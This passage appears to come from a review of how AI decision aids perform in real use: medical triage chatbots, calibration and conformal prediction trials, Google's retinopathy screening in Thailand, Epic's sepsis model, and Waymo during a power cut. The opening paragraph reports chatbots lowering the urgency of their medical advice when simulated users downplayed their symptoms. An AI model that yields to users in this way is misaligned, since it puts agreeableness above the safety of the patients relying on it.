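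*SIM-UT* (2026) found the same weakness in triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and the medical model MedGemma. When simulated users downplayed their symptoms without adding medical information, the chatbots lowered the urgency of their advice in the next reply. In a version for Kenya, the advice initially stayed urgent in only 2 of 9 scenarios. After the developers revised the system, the ChatGPT and MedGemma versions kept it urgent in every scenario of this kind, so developers can fix the fault if they test for it. Satisfaction scores would probably not reveal it, because people tend to rate agreeable replies highly.

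People can also miss good advice in a chatbot's reply. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a dizzy user who next needed to answer a specific question about the symptoms. The chatbot put that question at the very end of its reply, where a dizzy person could easily overlook it. An examiner who reads the whole reply might still mark it as correct. Missing the advice can have serious consequences because many people consult a chatbot before they see a professional. In a survey cited by *CARE-Bench*, 41% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

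### Calibrated confidence and what the user already knows

One possible remedy, showing people how confident the model is so that they know when to trust it, does not always work. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that even perfectly calibrated confidence can leave a rational user unable to make the best decisions.

This example is modeled on their proof, with invented numbers. A doctor must decide whether to treat each of 600 patients, and treating a healthy patient is as bad as leaving an ill one untreated. The doctor first forms a low, medium or high suspicion of illness, based partly on information the model lacks, and then sees the model's estimate. The patients fall into six groups of 100, and the table gives the number of ill patients in each.

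| Doctor's suspicion | Model says 40% | Model says 50% | Model says 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 20 | 80 | no patients |
| High | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The model is perfectly calibrated. Of the 300 patients with an estimate of 40%, 120 are ill, which is 40%. In the other two columns, 50% and 80% of patients are ill. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, since 20% of the low group, 50% of the medium group and 60% of the high group are ill.

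The best policy is to treat only the three groups in which 80 patients are ill. That gives the right decision for 480 of the 600 patients. But when the model predicts 50%, this policy requires the doctor to treat patients who arouse medium suspicion but not those who arouse high suspicion. A rational doctor wouldn't do that, because stronger suspicion should never count against treatment.

If the doctor sticks to that principle, the best available policy is to treat all four groups with high suspicion or an estimate of at least 50%. This gives 420 correct decisions, compared with 360 for the doctor alone or the model alone. The calibrated estimate is therefore useful, but 60 patients still get the wrong decision even though the doctor and the model together have the information needed to decide those cases correctly.

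This happens because calibration holds only on average. The patients with an estimate of 50% include one group in which 80% are ill and another in which 20% are, and only the doctor's suspicion distinguishes the two groups. The theorem is that infinitely many situations of this kind exist, including some in which the model's estimate is exactly the true probability given all the data it received. It doesn't establish how common they are in practice, and a doctor with good records for every combination of estimate and suspicion could in principle discover the exception.

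The proposed remedy is to align the model's confidence with the user's, meaning that the true probability of illness never falls when either or both go up. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that a rational user can then reach the best policy. Small reversals of this pattern cause only a small loss. When a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, reversals of at most α reduce accuracy by at most 2.5α, so reversals of 2 percentage points reduce it by at most 5 points.

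Developers can achieve alignment by calibrating the model separately for each level of the user's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the system would first ask the doctor for their level of suspicion. When the doctor's suspicion was high, it would then show 20% where it used to show 50%, and 80% where it used to show 40%. A doctor who treated every patient with an estimate above 50% would make all 480 right decisions. However, users must state their confidence each time before they see the advice, and the developer needs enough past cases at each confidence level.

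Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for such reversals in existing data from 471 people who had done four tasks with AI advice. In a task about recognising American cities, they found only one reversal, and people with advice ranked the answers better than the AI did alone. In the other three tasks, they found more reversals, and the AI alone did better than people with advice. In one of these, dating paintings, the AUC was 0.727 for people alone, 0.820 for people with advice and 0.867 for the AI. These results fit the theory, but the four tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, and those differences could also explain the results.

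A later experiment varied alignment within a single task. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, recruited 703 people for a card game. In each round, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's estimate and could change their guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers biased the visible cards so that players' confidence matched the AI's well in some groups and poorly in others.

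When their first guess was poor, players in the well-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the badly aligned group. However, these groups had also seen different cards. A fourth group is a better test of realignment, because its players saw the same selection of cards as the badly aligned group but had a realigned AI. The largest reversal fell from 20 to 12 percentage points, and players ended with the best guess about 2 points more often. Realignment therefore helped only slightly, and it needed data from another 302 players.

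### Trials of conformal prediction sets

The strongest evidence that a statistical guarantee can improve people's decisions comes from trials in which people saw conformal prediction sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial that randomly assigned 450 people across three tasks and three kinds of help. The tasks were to identify an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in an online comment, and the type of thing that a name in a sentence refers to.

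One group had no help, another saw the model's three most likely answers every time, and the third saw a conformal set, which was smaller when the model was more confident. The researchers gave both kinds of set the same coverage and told participants what it was, so any difference between these two groups had to come from the varying size of the conformal sets.

People with conformal sets were more accurate than people without help on all three tasks, and also more accurate than people who always saw three answers. All these differences were statistically significant. On the emotion task, for example, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, but they did not consistently make people faster.

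Participants also relied on the sets to a sensible degree. They could choose any answer, but they picked one from the set about as often as the set contained the correct answer.

| Task | Sets that should contain the right answer | Choices from the set | Accuracy of the model's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 95% | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 92% | 92% | 67.2% |
| Names | 98% | 99% | 91.1% |

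People with conformal sets did worse than the model's top answer (last column) on emotions and names. On objects they did better than the model, but so did people without help. The trial therefore shows that sets improve human decisions, but not that a person with a set always does better than the model alone.

Coverage alone is also a poor guide to how much a set will help. When Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient method on the emotion task, the average set grew from 2.49 answers to 2.77 and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. The target coverage was the same for both methods, so a buyer who compared the two systems by their guarantee would see no difference.

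### Limiting people to the set

Designers can require people to choose an answer from the model's prediction set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared this strict version with a lenient one that also allowed other answers. 2,751 people made 194,407 choices about photographs in 16 categories. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%. The strict version gave better results than the lenient one at every competitive level of coverage, so people who rejected the whole set were wrong too often for the freedom to answer outside it to help.

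In the strict version, where a person must choose from the prediction set, someone who would have found the right answer alone will get it wrong if the set omits it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) presents a method that keeps the frequency of this harm below a limit the designer chooses. Unusually, the guarantee covers people's decisions, though it relies on assumptions about how they choose. A stricter limit can lower average accuracy, so a hospital would have to decide how many mistakes caused by the system it would accept in return for fewer mistakes overall.

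Narrowing people's options can also work for a series of actions. In the experiment in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. Players whose options an AI had narrowed did about 30% better than players without help and over 2% better than the AI alone. In the tasks involving emotions and names, people with conformal sets had not outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone.

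### Who benefits from the sets

An average improvement can hide large differences between groups. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 600 people and three new tasks: guessing someone's occupation from a photograph, guessing it from a short biography, and recognising an emotion in a voice. The study compared ordinary conformal sets with sets that used a separate cut-off for each group to equalise coverage.

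For each group of people shown or described, the researchers calculated how much the sets raised the odds of a right answer. They then divided the largest benefit by the smallest, so a ratio of 1 means all groups benefited equally.

| Task and groups | Ordinary sets | Sets with equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph, by age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography, by gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
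| Emotion in a voice, by gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equalising coverage made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. In the photograph task, the equal-coverage sets raised the odds of a right answer by 37% for younger people and lowered them by 9% for older people, although the decrease was not statistically significant.

The likely explanation is the size of the sets. Some groups were harder for the model, so raising their coverage required adding answers to their sets. In the photograph task, equalizing coverage cut the largest coverage gap between age groups from 11.4 to 2.6 percentage points but raised the largest gap in average set size from 0.75 to 3.16 answers. Longer lists help people less, so the groups that were already difficult gained least.

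Cresswell and colleagues recommend that designers equalise the size of the sets instead. Their data only partly support this. A third method in the biography task produced sets of almost the same average size for men and women, yet its ratio was 1.34, as high as with equal coverage. Set size seems to matter more than coverage, but neither is a substitute for measuring people's decisions in each group.

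### How far the trials carry over

In the trials of conformal sets, members of the public answered simple questions and received small payments for right answers. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez say studies with experts such as doctors are still needed and would be expensive. Doctors have knowledge the model lacks, so a set might help them less than it helped the participants, or a strict rule might do more harm.

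The researchers compared conformal sets with fixed-size sets or with no help, but not with calibrated probabilities, which a hospital could show instead. Hullman and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear account of how conformal sets affect decisions compared with other ways of presenting uncertainty.

The guarantee was also well founded, because the researchers drew the test questions from the same collection as the calibration cases. In other settings, coverage may depend on a large calibration set or on repeated recalibration. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians and regulators can easily overlook this.

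Participants in the trials by Cresswell and colleagues practised on 20 examples and saw the correct answer after every choice. They could quickly learn when to trust the sets. A radiologist may wait months to find out whether a mammogram showed cancer, and a lecturer may never find out whether a student wrote the essay.

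## When hospital practice differs from the test conditions

In the trials of conformal sets, researchers decided what each participant saw and when. Clinics rarely have that control. Staff may record different things from those in the test data, or record them at a different point in a patient's care. The person who has to respond to a result may lack the time or means to do so. In Thailand, nurses gave Google's eye-screening tool poorer photographs than its developers had used for training. At an American hospital, a sepsis model's scores depended on tests and treatments that doctors ordered only after they suspected sepsis.

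### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but early detection and treatment can preserve a patient's sight. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses therefore photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the results could take up to ten weeks.

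In earlier tests, Google's deep-learning system had identified diabetic retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy, and it could return a result in under ten minutes. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when nurses used it. They visited 11 Thai clinics over eight months, watched the screenings and interviewed the staff.

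The developers had trained the system on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any photograph below a set standard, since a blur or a dark patch can hide signs of disease. But the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images.

Poor photographs are a problem outside Thailand too. MDedge reports an American comparison in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. The specialist clinics had a trained photographer, while primary care relied on medical assistants.

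When the system rejected a photograph in the Thai clinics, nurses had to refer the patient to a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if they saw no sign of disease in the picture. This was difficult for patients who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses lost time trying to retake or edit rejected pictures. The clinics also had to upload every image, and several had slow connections. One nurse told the researchers that people had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only 10 of them in the first two hours.

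All of these problems could occur without the model misjudging an eye. When the system rejected a photograph in Thailand, somebody could lose a day's wages, whereas developers can leave rejected photographs out of a laboratory test.

Google's team responded by changing the referral rule. According to *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), eye specialists began to review the rejected photographs alongside the patients' records before patients had to travel. This reduced unnecessary journeys, missed work and anxiety, which is good evidence that the original rule was a significant cause of the harm.

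The tool also let nurses identify a positive case immediately and refer the patient sooner. Beede and colleagues found that doctors often dismissed nurses' own readings, and some nurses hoped the tool would support those readings.

### Good accuracy in the same programme

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured the system's accuracy in a study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites from December 2018 to March 2020. This appears to be the study that the fieldwork accompanied, although its results came out two years later. Retina specialists in the region also read every image, and a separate panel of specialists supplied the reference diagnoses.

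| Detection of sight-threatening disease | Google's system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The system found more of the dangerous cases than the specialists did, with about the same rate of false alarms. It therefore remained accurate outside the laboratory, in the same national programme where nurses had struggled with rejected photographs and slow uploads.

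A system can have high specificity and still cause many needless trips to a specialist, as this invented example shows. A clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 need a specialist. The system rejects the photographs of 200 people, and sick and healthy people are equally likely to be rejected. If all 200 have to travel to a specialist, 180 of them do so needlessly. Among the 720 healthy people with usable photographs, a specificity of 95.4% produces 33 false referrals. A perfect model would spare those 33 people the trip, but brighter rooms, or a specialist who looks at the rejected photographs first, could spare most of the 180.

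In the study, staff referred 2,412 patients (31.5%). The reasons included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as disease, so this figure is not the share of patients who had retinopathy.

In their commentary *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) accept the accuracy results but call the expected benefits "implied but unproven". One was that patients who got an immediate result would be more likely to go to their specialist appointment. Yuan and Lee also point out that the national programme's usual graders are not retina specialists, so the system and those graders together might do worse than the study suggests. Even if more patients went to their appointments, the health service might have nobody available to treat them.

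A randomised trial in Tanzania has since tested whether patients see a specialist after screening. People who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to go, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's announcement, *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). A Chinese news report, 焦作网's *AI辅助筛查有助于糖尿病患者及时接受眼科诊疗* (2026), gives the figures. The trial enrolled 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. Among those who needed a referral, 35.9% of the AI group saw an eye specialist within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the group with ordinary screening. Those who went waited an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the other group.

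The researchers think that part of the difference came from the conversation after the screening. Staff with an instant result could advise the patient face to face, whereas patients in the other group often got a phone call weeks later. The tool's main advantage may therefore be its speed, which slow connections undermined in some Thai clinics. Still, nearly two-thirds of the people in the AI group who needed a specialist did not see one within eight weeks.

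Google has since licensed its model to companies in India and Thailand. Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* announced a target of 6 million free screenings over ten years and plans for use in Thai public hospitals. Wang (2025), in *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy*, puts the Thai share at about 1 million. Both announcements report more than 600,000 screenings worldwide so far. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* gives the same figure for the Indian state of Tamil Nadu alone, so nearly all use of the tool seems to have been in India.

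Thailand's health ministry plans to expand AI screening in general. In November 2026 it signed an agreement with the drug company Bayer that aims to raise the number of people screened from 2 million to 4 million, the Thai news site Sanook reported. At that scale, a 5% rejection rate would affect 200,000 people.

### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan

The American company Epic makes patient-record software that serves about half of US patients. In 2018 it released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The only prior evidence of the model's accuracy was Epic's own report of AUCs up to 0.83. The model was proprietary, and hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

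In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used sepsis model and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6 on its scale of 0 to 100, the model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

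This was an ordinary statistical failure. The model ranked Michigan's patients poorly, and the same kind of test that Epic had reported was enough to show it. On this evidence alone, the case would not count as a failure of a model that had met its criterion. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, so Epic's figure may have been accurate for some hospitals and badly wrong for others.

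### Before and after the blood culture

In a later Michigan study, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found a less familiar problem in the model's scores for 77,000 adults at the university's hospital, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. They calculated the AUC three times, each time restricting the scores to an earlier part of the patient's stay. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* reports the results.

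| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores during the stay | 0.87 |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Scores before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Doctors usually order a blood culture, a laboratory test for bacteria in the blood, because they suspect a serious infection. Before that order, the model ranked septic patients above the others only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

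The likely explanation is that the model's inputs included signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Its score could rise after a doctor had ordered a test or started antibiotics, because patients who get them are more likely to have sepsis, and a model trained to predict accurately learns to use that association. But an alert that depends on those steps comes too late to prompt the doctor to take them.

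An extreme case shows how well such a model can score. Imagine a program that ignores the patient's condition and gives a score of 1 if somebody has ordered a blood culture and 0 if nobody has. Suppose that doctors order cultures for 80% of the patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. In a random pair of patients, one with sepsis and one without, there are three possibilities:

- The septic patient alone has an order in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of pairs, and the program ranks the pair correctly.
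- Both or neither have an order in 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of pairs. These are ties, and the AUC counts each tie as half.
- The other patient alone has an order in the remaining 2%, and the program ranks the pair wrongly.

The AUC is 72% + 13% = 85%. Before anyone orders a culture, every patient has a score of 0, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 50%. The 85% is correct, but it measures how well the doctors choose whom to test.

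Epic's model used more information than this program, and the Michigan study does not show how much each input contributed, but the pattern is similar. Someone who looked only at the figure for the whole stay would have concluded that the model met a demanding criterion. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably not help either, since a blood culture order is a familiar entry in a patient's record.

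The timing may also explain part of the gap between Epic's figures and the 2021 validation. Michigan's result of 0.63 is close to the 0.62 for scores from before sepsis onset, and Epic's upper figure is close to the 0.87 for the whole stay. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list three possible reasons for the discrepancy: the use of antibiotics as a predictor, outcome labels that did not reflect clinical criteria, and differences between hospitals.

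The strictest test uses only the scores from before a doctor ordered cultures, because those are the hours when a doctor could learn something new from an alert. They are also the hours when there is least to go on, since doctors order cultures quickly for patients who look very ill, and any model would do worse on them. The test could seem unfair for that reason, but Epic's second model later did much better on a similar one.

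### COVID-19 and the switch-off

Practice can also change after a hospital has tested a model. During the first wave of COVID-19, Michigan switched the Epic model off. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues recount in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* that the alert rate had more than doubled from its pre-pandemic level.

Severe COVID-19 can cause fever, rapid breathing and failing organs, as bacterial sepsis does, so the model did not reliably distinguish them. It is debatable how many of the extra alerts were false, since the virus can itself cause sepsis. But even an alert that was correct by the definition of sepsis could prompt the wrong response, because a sepsis alert normally leads staff to consider antibiotics, which do not treat a virus.

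After the switch-off, Michigan resumed using the original model for live alerts before it moved to Epic's second version in November 2024.

Alerts do not always surge in this way. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues used older records to build models of sepsis, delirium and kidney injury for two German hospitals, then tested them on later years, up to 2021. The AUCs stayed stable and alerts did not surge during the pandemic, although the calibration of the sepsis and delirium models shifted. The researchers had removed inputs that usually appear only after a doctor suspects the illness, which may have helped.

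The German result is weaker evidence than a live trial would provide. The researchers used stored records, so no nurse or doctor had to deal with the alerts. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a medical software company. The study also had another form of the timing problem, because the diagnosis codes did not show when an illness began. The researchers therefore counted an alert as correct even if it came after the onset.

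### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. The original was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, while the new one combines many decision trees. Hospitals can also adjust the new model using their own past records. According to Wong and colleagues, the new version addressed the earlier concerns about method.

The second version of the model was tested on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, excluding scores produced after the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. It fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the test also excluded scores produced after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a body culture or a lactate test (a blood test used in suspected sepsis). The original model did worse on both tests at all four systems. The second version is therefore based on a measured criterion,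 and most of its accuracy does not depend on doctors' orders.

To compare the systems, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the septic patients.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Patients with sepsis | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% | 35 |
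| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% | 21 |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its septic patients. The system with the highest AUC also did not have the highest share of correct flags. Oregon had a lower AUC than MetroHealth, but its flagged patients were more likely to have sepsis because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon.

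The last two columns differ because one counts flagged patients and the other counts high scores. At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients developed sepsis at some point in their stay. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and most high scores come long before sepsis or in patients who never develop it. Only one in 35 high scores came within 12 hours of onset. A seller could quote either figure truthfully. The second is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to go to the bedside now, while the first would be enough for a team that keeps a list of patients to watch.

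The share of septic patients the model catches also depends on the speed of the hospital's laboratory. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of care unless a complete blood count is available, because the scores vary too much without one. Patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count therefore had no usable prediction, and Wong and colleagues excluded them. They made up 9.8% of septic patients at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the rest, so at Michigan it caught about 42% of all septic patients. Many of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill that nobody needed an alert, but a hospital that expected the model to catch 60% of all its septic patients would find that it caught fewer.

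By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first.

### More alerts than staff can answer

When most alerts are false, people begin to dismiss even the true ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. At Duke University's hospital, pop-up warnings about sepsis came so often that staff learned to ignore them, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. Duke's researchers therefore sent the alerts from their new model to the rapid response nurses, who passed the information on to doctors.

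A better model doesn't necessarily reduce alert fatigue. Based on the Michigan figures, the second version would flag about 19% of patients at the threshold in the table, compared with 18% in the 2021 validation. It would catch 60% of septic patients instead of 33%, a large improvement, although the two studies defined sepsis differently and covered different groups of patients. But only 13% of the flagged patients would have sepsis, compared with 12% before. A nurse who knew from experience that seven in eight alerts were false would see almost no difference and have little reason to start answering them.

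Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that suppressed further alerts for eight hours after the first. The rule cut the total considerably, but the share of correct alerts remained low. Silencing can also suppress a needed alert if a patient deteriorates a few hours after a nurse has dismissed the first one.

The remaining options concern how staff respond to alerts. Wong and colleagues suggest that a nurse could check each flagged patient at the bedside, or that the team could discuss the patient, before anyone starts treatment. Both take staff time. Few alerts went unanswered in San Diego's COMPOSER project, but it followed six months of preparation and sent each nurse fewer than two alerts a month. A ward that gets several in a shift may leave more unanswered.

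None of the four health systems changed its workflow when it replaced the first Epic model with the second, so the same people received the alerts through the same channels. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

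## Driving systems with good crash statistics that failed in operation

Companies that run driverless cars can count crashes on public roads and compare the rate with that of human drivers, which is more direct evidence about outcomes than a sepsis model's AUC. A crash rate also reflects the effects of sensors, brakes and maintenance, as well as the model's outputs. But it covers only crashes, and only under the conditions in which the cars have driven so far. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a very good crash rate in December 2025, when its cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut.

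### Crashes per million miles

American drivers have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles and 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). A company can divide its crashes by its mileage and compare the results with these rates, or preferably with rates for the same cities and types of road.

Small numbers of crashes make the comparison uncertain. Suppose driverless cars had 4 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 20, a reduction of 80%. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 49% to 95%. Over ten times the distance, if driverless cars had 40 crashes and human drivers would have had 200, the interval narrows to between 73% and 86%.

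Fatal crashes are so rare that estimating their rate takes far more driving. If a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper limit on its fatal crash rate is about 3/n, because a fleet with that rate would have a 5% chance (e⁻³) of driving n miles without one. To bring the limit below a human rate of 1.3 per 100 million miles, the fleet must drive about 230 million miles without a fatal crash. One fatal crash, even one that another driver caused, raises the required distance to about 365 million miles.

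A smaller advantage takes much longer to establish. If the fleet's rate were 20% below the human rate, the same test would take roughly 5 billion miles. In late 2025 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that pace the test would take nearly 50 years, although Waymo's weekly mileage has since risen.

### Waymo's record

The latest peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers is a 2025 paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises its results for eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and injury crashes involving a single vehicle also fell significantly. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*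 (2026), a paper on insurance, reports overall figures from earlier work and a comparison based on insurance claims.

| Miles driven | What the researchers counted | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% lower |
| 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 55% lower |
| 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88% lower |
| 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | 92% lower |

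The insurance study also compared Waymo's cars with other new cars, which have automatic braking and similar aids, and the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Waymo has to report its crashes, while people often don't report minor ones to the police. The researchers adjusted for this, but the result depends on their estimate of how many of human drivers' crashes go unreported.

Waymo's employees also wrote or co-wrote these studies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* partially checks their findings by comparing the mix of crash types in reports to the regulator, without using the company's mileage figures. Its results are consistent with theirs, but they cannot show how often the cars crash.

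Even with these reservations, an 80% reduction in injury crashes is so large that considerable error in the benchmark would not erase it. The prior evidence is strong because it rests on a measured criterion, and a better one than most of the hospital models had. A harder objection to answer is that the studies leave out failures that don't cause crashes, such as a car blocking an ambulance without touching it.

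### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes the car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when its fleet was smaller. The checks had worked during smaller power cuts.

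Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had little trouble for the first few hours, and the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals over the day. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

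The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars, since only 829 robotaxis were in the area. Some of the stops also had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars also obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that city dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and that in one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold. A Waymo representative told the hearing that the company "did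 not perform well in that regard".

The cars could recognise a dark signal and cross the intersection correctly, so prompt answers would probably have prevented many of the stops without any change to the driving software. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, called the event an operational management failure.

### One car's record and a fleet's queue

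The number of stops per mile is the same whether 800 cars each stop once on different days or all stop on the same evening. Remote workers can deal with each car within seconds when the stops are on different days, but when they are all on the same evening, cars may have to wait for a free worker.

An invented example shows how suddenly the delays can appear. A fleet has 800 cars, and each moving car reaches six dark signals an hour. Ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. Waiting cars send no further requests, so the queue grows until the cars still moving send exactly 1,200 an hour.

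| Share of dark signals at which a car sends a request | Requests per hour if no car had to wait | Cars waiting at any time | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 960 | About 8, each with a worker already answering | Under a minute |
| 30% | 1,440 | About 133 | 7 minutes |
| 40% | 1,920 | About 300 | 15 minutes |

When the share rises from 20% to 30%, the fleet goes from normal service to more than a hundred stationary cars. Each car follows the same cautious rule in every row, and that rule may well prevent collisions. Testing one car, or a thousand cars on ordinary days, would not reveal the problem, because the delay depends on how many other cars need help at the same time.

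The real queue was probably worse than this simple one, because stopped cars are themselves obstacles. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, pointed out on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Somebody may then have to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote workers handle each car separately.

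Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. The second change addresses the cause more directly, but cars now cross more dark intersections without a human check. Waymo presumably had a reason for those checks, so its crash record from before the change is weaker evidence about how safely the cars now cross dark intersections.

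Waymo declined to say at the city hearing how many cars it has for each remote worker. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out how large a surge the company could handle. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued after the power cut that regulators should set rules for remote assistance.

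### School buses in Austin

In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out, then drove past them. American drivers must stop for such buses. The problem began as a fault in the driving software, so it only partly fits the subject of this report.

Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the cause to an interaction between an existing feature and a software release dated 20 August. The feature moves the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the release, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo car as obstructing the school bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

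Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July, before this release. The crash statistics from those miles applied to the new software only if it drove the same way as the old. This condition resembles the exchangeability assumption in conformal prediction, and a company that updates its software every few weeks repeatedly violates the condition.

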